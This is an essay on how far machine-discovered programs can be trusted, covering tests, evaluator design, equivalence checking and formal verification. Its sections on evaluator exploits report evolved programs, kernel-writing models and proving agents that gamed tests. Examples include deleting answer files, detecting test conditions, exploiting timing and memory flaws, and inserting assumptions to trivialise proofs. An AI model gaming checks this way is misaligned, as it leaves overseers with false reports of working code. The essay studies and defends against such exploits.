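To test whether people can understand a discovered program, researchers could teach one group of programmers a short machine-made function that has proved useful on many tasks, and teach another group an unfamiliar human-made function of about the same length. Both groups would trace a run of their function, predict its output on new inputs, make a specified change, and say which alterations would break it and why. The researchers would then repeat the experiment with better names, worked examples and lessons that introduced one part at a time.

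If performance on the machine-made function rose to match the other group's, the function had only lacked a good explanation. If people could handle each part separately but did worse as the researchers combined more of them, and the same happened with human-made functions of equal size, the likely problem would be length. If people kept failing on a short function however it was explained, but easily learned others of the same length, that would suggest they could not grasp the abstraction. Even then, the result would apply only to the people and teaching methods tested, and a single person who later learned the function would overturn it.

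## What makes a discovered program safe to use

A programmer who can't follow a machine-made function might still be able to use it safely, given good enough evidence about what it does. That evidence has to support five separate claims:

1. The program passes its tests.
2. It meets its specification on every permitted input.
3. The specification says what people want.
4. The program has no harmful effects outside the specification.
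5. People can repair or change the program later.

Each claim can be true when the next one is false, as a program for sorting three numbers shows:

| True | False | Example |
|---|---|---|
| It passes its tests | It meets its specification on every input | It sorts every list in the tests but gets [2, 2, 1] wrong |
| It meets its specification on every input | The specification says what people want | The specification asks only for a list in ascending order, and the program always returns [0, 0, 0] |
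| The specification says what people want | It has no harmful effects outside the specification | It returns the right list but overwrites memory that other code is using |
| It has no harmful effects outside the specification | People can repair or change it later | It works, but nobody can see how to make it sort in descending order |

### Thirteen tests for a three-item sort

A routine that sorts three 32-bit numbers has 2^96 possible inputs, or about 8 × 10^28. At a million tests a second, trying them all would take about 2.5 × 10^15 years. But if the routine only copies the numbers and compares them with one another, 13 tests cover every case.

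Three numbers can come in 13 orders, counting ties. Six have no ties, such as [1, 2, 3] and [3, 1, 2], six have two equal numbers, such as [1, 1, 2] and [2, 1, 2], and one has all three equal. The list [−7, 900, 52] has the same order as [1, 3, 2], so every comparison gives the same result for both lists, and the routine takes the same branches and makes the same copies. If it sorts [1, 3, 2] correctly, it also correctly sorts [−7, 900, 52] and every other list in that order.

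The tests with ties are necessary. Suppose a routine counts how many of the other numbers are smaller than each number, then puts the number that many places after the first position. It correctly sorts all six lists that have no ties, but given [2, 2, 1], it puts the 1 in first place and both 2s in second place, which leaves nothing for third place.

The 13 tests are no longer enough if the routine compares two numbers by computing a − b and treating a as larger when the result is positive. A register holds a limited range of numbers, and results outside that range wrap around. With 8-bit numbers, which run from −128 to 127, −100 − 100 gives −200 + 256 = 56 instead of −200, so the routine treats −100 as larger than 100.

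Here is what happens when such a routine compares the first two items, then the last two, then the first two again, swapping each pair that seems to be in the wrong order:

| Step | [1, 3, 2] | [−100, 100, 0] |
|---|---|---|
| First two | 1 − 3 gives −2, no swap | −100 − 100 gives 56, swap to [100, −100, 0] |
| Last two | 3 − 2 gives 1, swap to [1, 2, 3] | −100 − 0 gives −100, no swap |
| First two | 1 − 2 gives −1, no swap | 100 − (−100) gives −56, no swap |
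| Result | [1, 2, 3] | [100, −100, 0] |

A routine that compares numbers by subtracting them can sort one list of three numbers but fail on another with the same order, because large differences can overflow. It would still pass 13 tests covering every possible order, including ties, if they used only the numbers 1 to 3. Before relying on those tests, someone has to check that the routine only copies and compares numbers. AlphaDev ensured this for its sorting routines by limiting the instructions they could use. For 8-bit numbers, it would be simpler to test all 16.8 million inputs, which takes 17 seconds at a million tests per second.

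### How programs have beaten their evaluators

Weak tests are more dangerous when a search chooses the program, because the search tries many candidates and keeps the ones that score well. Some of these may be evaluator exploits, programs that score well through a flaw in the evaluator without doing the intended task.

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 anecdotes from researchers who work with evolving programs and simulated creatures. Several concern GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving them until they pass a set of tests. When researchers gave it a faulty sorting program and tested only whether the output was in order, GenProg made the program return an empty list, which passed. In other experiments, the evaluator compared each program's output with correct answers stored in files. One program deleted the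 files, and the evaluator then gave perfect scores to that program and its competitors. A limit on processor time led to programs that slept forever, since sleeping uses none.

The sorting tests never checked that the output contained the same items as the input, which is half of the specification. The programs could access the stored answers. The limit on processor time didn't limit elapsed time.

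An overflow like the one in the three-item sort also produced false scores in a simulator. In 1997, Feldt was evolving software to control the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Programs with nearly perfect scores appeared almost at once, because they applied forces so large that the simulator's calculation wrapped around to zero, which counted as a very gentle stop.

Programs can also behave differently during a test. Ofria wanted to stop digital organisms from evolving to reproduce faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed any that reproduced faster than its parent. The test inputs never changed, and the organisms evolved to recognise them and stop reproducing during the test. After he varied the inputs, organisms still passed by only sometimes performing the tasks that sped up their reproduction.

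Lehman and colleagues chose these stories from 90 submissions because they were interesting, so the collection can't show how often exploits occur. Later work on graphics processors gives some numbers on how often they do.

### Sakana's speed-ups

In February 2025, Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolution to write GPU kernels, the routines that run on a graphics processor. The company claimed the kernels could run 10 to 100 times faster than the equivalent code in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library.

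Outsiders then tried and failed to verify the speed-ups. The newsletter Import AI (2025) credits a Twitter user who examined some of the kernels. According to *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains*, the company acknowledged that some kernels had bypassed the correctness check by exploiting a memory flaw in the evaluator.

*EvoEngineer* (2025) reports new measurements of the kernels Sakana released. The speed-up fell from 1.13 to 0.82, which means the kernels were typically slower than PyTorch, and the number of successful tasks fell from 63 to 22. The original figures came from scripts that Sakana had not published, so the two sets are not strictly comparable. The EvoEngineer researchers then fixed the flaw that had let the evaluator reward false improvements and reran the method. It reached a median speed-up of 1.10, so it could produce real improvements.

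Sakana's researchers later found similar problems in KernelBench, a widely used set of 250 tasks. Lange, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Robust Agentic CUDA Kernel Benchmarking, Verification, and Optimization*, report that their new system averaged a speed-up of 3.13 times on 200 of the tasks, but only 1.49 times after they excluded tasks with loopholes. Some faulty kernels had appeared to run 50 to 120 times faster. KernelBench also tested each kernel on only one input configuration, so a kernel could pass without working on any other. *Kernel Contracts* (2026) proposes generating tests from the full range of input shapes a kernel is supposed to handle.

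Exploits can be common while a system is training. In an early version of *CUDA-L1* (2025), which trained a model to write faster kernels, 82 of 250 programs (32.8%) exploited a flaw in how the evaluator measured time, making the overall speed-up appear to be 18-fold. This rate comes from one evaluator before its developers fixed it, so other systems could have very different rates.

*Kevin* (2025), another study of kernel-writing models, reports that exploits typically appear when a task is too hard for the model. If the model can't write a correct kernel, an exploit may be the only output that earns a reward, and training then reinforces it. Switching to a stronger model did not completely solve the problem, because that model sometimes optimised the easy operations and left the important ones to PyTorch.

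Rates are hard to compare between studies because the studies count different things. *SpecBench* (2026) counts any change that improves the public score without improving a private one. This includes ordinary overfitting, such as the code-evolution runs that improved on public tests and got worse on private ones, even if no program exploited a flaw.

### Building a better evaluator

Evaluators can prevent many of these exploits. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026) groups the ones it observed into hiding work from the timer, reusing results from earlier runs, and interfering with the test environment. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) runs its timing and accuracy checks in separate processes that the kernel being tested can't reach. It also tests kernels inside a complete AI framework, because a kernel that passes on its own may still fail there.

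The evaluator also needs a suitable error tolerance. GPU kernels often round numbers differently from the reference code, so requiring an exact match is too strict. But if the correct answers are all about 0.00001 and the evaluator allows errors of up to 0.001, a program that returns only zeros will pass. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) therefore compares errors with the size of the correct answers. It also rechecks every claimed speed-up in an isolated process.

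Before testing kernels, Lange and colleagues had language models check them for errors. On small sets of examples, the models judged correctly 73% to 82% of the time, depending on the type of error. These checks are useful for saving computer time but far too unreliable to show that a kernel is safe.

### Comparing strange code with simple code

A better evaluator still tests only some of the inputs. Equivalence checking can cover them all by comparing a discovered program with a simpler one that people already trust. A tool translates both programs into logical formulas, and another program, called a solver, searches for an input for which their results differ. If it proves that none exists, the programs are equivalent. If it finds one, the programmer has a test that the new program fails.

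AlphaDev's swap move, which takes the smaller of A and B instead of the smallest of A, B and C, is small enough to check by hand. The solver would look for numbers that satisfy

B ≤ C and min(A, B, C) ≠ min(A, B)

When B ≤ C, the minimum of A and B always equals the minimum of A, B and C, because if C is the smallest number, B must equal it. Without that condition, the solver could return the counterexample A = 3, B = 2 and C = 1, where the minimum of A and B is 2 but the minimum of all three is 1. Leaving C out is therefore safe only after the step that puts B and C in order, and a programmer who moved this shortcut elsewhere could break the routine.

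The tool translates each instruction into a formula according to the processor's rules, whether a person or a search wrote the code, so it doesn't need to recognise the shortcut or have an explanation of why it works. For very short programs, a computer can skip the formulas and test every possible input. Massalin's sign function has one 32-bit input, so there are about 4.3 billion cases, and a computer testing a million a second would finish in about 72 minutes.

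Loops make equivalence checking harder because the number of steps can depend on the input. A proof about a loop usually needs an invariant, a statement that is true before the loop starts and remains true after each pass. If a loop finds the largest number in a list, the invariant could be that the variable `best` holds the largest number read so far. At the end of the list, `best` must then hold the largest number in the whole list. Finding an invariant for an unfamiliar algorithm can be difficult because it has to capture much of why the algorithm works.

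Equivalence checking also requires a trustworthy program to compare against. If that program has a bug, an equivalent program has the same bug.

### Proving that a program meets its specification

Formal verification doesn't need a reference program. It provides a machine-checked proof that a program meets a stated specification on all permitted inputs.

Some tools, such as Dafny and Verus, work out what has to be true for the program to be correct and rely on solvers to prove most of it automatically. With others, such as Lean, Isabelle and Rocq (formerly called Coq), a person or a language model writes a proof that the tool checks. This second group can handle more difficult proofs but usually requires much more work. For example, verifying the seL4 operating-system kernel took more than 200,000 lines of proof for about 7,500 lines of C (Zhang, Li and colleagues, *VeriBase*, 2026).

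Language models can do much of this work even though they make mistakes, because the proof checker rejects any step that doesn't follow. *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025) tested models on writing both a program and its proof from a formal specification. They succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, though the sets of tasks were not identical.

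Bursuc and colleagues also report that the success rate on an easier task, adding missing proof hints to existing Dafny programs, rose from 68% to 96% in about a year. The 96% figure counts every task that at least one model solved. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) reports about 89% for the best single model.

More recent models have completed some much harder proofs. *Harnessing Code Agents for Automatic Software Verification* (Kan, Kan and Ertel, 2026) removed the proofs from Iris, a library for verifying programs whose parts run at the same time and share memory. Claude Opus 4.7 proved all 4,257 lemmas again, 79% of them on the first attempt. It also proved 217 lemmas about Rust's standard libraries.

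The original proofs were public, so the model may have seen them in training. Kan and colleagues report that, apart from trivial one-line proofs, the model's proofs differed from the originals. The model also proved 72 lemmas that nobody had yet proved in Lean, though many had counterparts in the original library. In all these tests, people had already chosen the lemmas, which is a large part of organising a difficult proof.

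Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) tested in *Vero* whether agents could do more of that organising. They translated parts of 43 real software projects into Lean, and agents had to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, satisfied 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 projects. Ten projects were not completed by any agent, even when the agents were given the code and only had to write the proofs. The agents had 90 minutes per project, so these results are not an upper limit.

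An agent could exploit even a proof checker by adding an assumption that makes the theorem trivial or by changing the specification. To prevent this, Ye and colleagues copied only the parts that agents were allowed to write into a fresh version of the project and rejected unapproved assumptions. In 14% of the cases where the best agent failed to meet the specification, their grader classed the result as an attempt to cheat.

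### VeriBase's functions and theorems

In Vero, agents that completed a project usually wrote helper lemmas and used them for several specifications. VeriBase goes further by building a permanent library of functions and theorems about them.

VeriBase began with 4,191 programming tasks, and its agent solved and verified 3,835 of them. One task was to sort whole numbers by their last digit. The solution included a function that inserts a number into a list already sorted that way. VeriBase replaced the last digit with a parameter, `key`, to produce `insertByKey`, which can insert an item into a list sorted by any property. It also generalised a theorem stating that the new list contains the inserted item and everything in the old list. Lean then checked the new code and its proof.

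VeriBase kept a function or theorem only if something similar occurred in at least three tasks, and merged overlapping ones. The finished library had 1,609 code definitions and 3,239 theorems.

Zhang and colleagues tested the library with three language models on three sets of verification tasks. The average success rate rose from 63.0% to 73.0%, with the same time limit of 30 minutes per task. It reached 78.5% when they added a second library made from tasks similar to the test tasks.

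How VeriBase organised the library made a large difference. GLM 5.2 solved 69% of one set of tasks with no library, 72% with the original solutions to consult instead, and 85% with both libraries. When the researchers left out the step that filters and merges functions, the library was larger and disorganised, and GLM 5.2 solved only 65%, less than with no library.

Unlike LEGO-Prover, the models also reused what was in the libraries. Of 661 successful solutions, at least 173 cited a library theorem and at least 117 used library code. The true numbers may be higher, because an automatic proof step can use a theorem without naming it.

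VeriBase is not good evidence that machines can discover new abstractions. Programmers have long used functions like `insertByKey`, and keeping only what occurs in several tasks favours familiar abstractions. But its design could make an unfamiliar library safer to use, because a programmer could rely on a function's theorems without reading its code.

Relying on theorems works only if they cover everything the programmer needs. Only 918 of the 1,609 code definitions have a theorem that refers to them directly. The theorem about what `insertByKey` returns would also be true of a function that always put the new item at the front of the list, so a programmer who needs the result to be in order also needs a theorem about its order.

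### Whether proof can replace understanding

People may not need to understand a program to use it safely if a machine-checked proof covers every input. The argument is that they want to understand a program mainly to be confident it will do what they want. Such a proof provides more confidence than reading the code, because a reader can overlook a case.

Kan and colleagues come close to this view when they write that "trust is free" because the checker rejects anything incorrect. Bursuc and colleagues imagine a future in which people write only specifications. Neither group claims that understanding has become unnecessary.

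One weakness in the argument is that a specification can be incomplete. Suppose a program has to sort [21, 11] by last digit. Both [21, 11] and [11, 21] are in order and contain the right items, so a program that returns either could be proved correct. But someone who sorts emails by date and then by sender may expect each sender's emails to stay in date order. To guarantee that, the specification would need to define how tied items are ordered.

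Specifications can themselves be wrong. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of their translated specifications, they found a handful that trivial programs could satisfy. Ye and colleagues let agents prove that a specification was impossible to meet, which exposed several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method can't detect a specification that is too weak, because programs can still meet it. People therefore still have to understand the specification, which may be difficult if it describes an unfamiliar abstraction.

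A proof about a program's output doesn't cover its running time either. Ye and colleagues found five cases in which an agent replaced an efficient algorithm with a simpler, slower one that was easier to verify. The agents proved all 250 specifications in those cases, compared with 201 when they had to use the original algorithms. The new programs were correct but might be too slow for someone who needed the original speed.

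A program's running time can also reveal secrets. If a program checks a password one letter at a time and stops at the first mistake, a longer delay means more of the guess was right. Someone who could measure the delays precisely would need at most 208 guesses to find an eight-letter password, instead of up to 209 billion. A specification can set time limits or forbid timing differences that reveal secrets, but proving that a program meets it requires an accurate model of the processor.

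A proof that a program's output is correct can mislead if it relies on an inaccurate model of the machine. Lean's ordinary integers have no size limit, so a − b is positive exactly when a is larger than b, and someone could use them to prove that the three-item sort with subtraction is correct. The proof would be valid, but an 8-bit processor would return [100, −100, 0]. Zhang and colleagues note that anyone applying their theorems to C or Rust programs has to establish how those programs correspond to the Lean versions. A model with fixed-size numbers would reveal the overflow, but it would not include every physical effect, such as the heat that disrupted Thompson's circuit.

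Verified programs also need maintenance. A change to one function can invalidate proofs elsewhere, and Ye and colleagues saw agents break existing proofs by rewriting code. Kan and colleagues describe their model's first proofs as verbose and brittle, so they had another agent tidy them. If automatic proving becomes reliable enough, a machine could write a new program and proof whenever the specification changes, but Vero did not test maintenance. If a verified program misbehaves, someone still has to find which assumption was wrong, which is easier if they know how the program works.

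One valid reply to these objections is that an individual user doesn't need to understand everything they rely on. Few programmers have read their compiler's code, and nobody has to read all 4,257 Iris proofs to trust them.

The comparison is stronger for proofs than for compilers. People write compilers, maintain them and report their faults, so somebody usually understands the part that goes wrong. A newly discovered program might have no history of use and nobody who understands it. This matters less for a proof, because the same checker can verify a proof from any source.

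The argument therefore holds for a program's inner workings if the specification covers what people need and the proof uses an accurate model of the machine. People still have to understand the specification and the model. Reading the specification instead of the program saves a great deal of effort when the specification is much simpler, as with sorting. But Bursuc and colleagues point out that specifications in existing benchmarks sometimes repeat the algorithm, and those are no easier to read than the program.

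### Checks for a routine, a library and a language

For a small routine, the best check is usually a proof that it is equivalent to a simple version for the number sizes the real processor uses. Someone should also measure the routine's speed with an independent evaluator and check which registers and memory it changes. If programmers keep the simple version, they can switch back to it when the faster one fails or their needs change, so they don't need to know how to repair the faster one.

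A learned library needs more, because a faulty function affects every program that calls it. Each function should have theorems about its results and a clear statement of when programmers may use it. To test whether the theorems are strong enough, researchers could break a function and see whether any of its proofs fail. If `insertByKey` put every item at the front and all its proofs still worked, the library would need another theorem. After a function changes, the system should recheck everything that depends on it. VeriBase does this by recompiling the affected parts of its library, and it repairs or undoes edits that fail. Comprehension tests would show whether programmers can choose the right function and change it correctly.

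A new language has to be safe for programs that nobody has written yet. RustBelt, a project built on Iris, shows the kind of proof required. Rust's rules prevent many memory errors, but some of its standard libraries contain code that bypasses those rules. RustBelt proves for the core of Rust that programs can use such libraries without losing the protection. A new language would also need a reliable compiler, ideally one proved to preserve what programs do, as CompCert, a C compiler, has been. Even with both proofs, a program could sort a list incorrectly, so programmers would still need to specify what each program should do and check that it does it.
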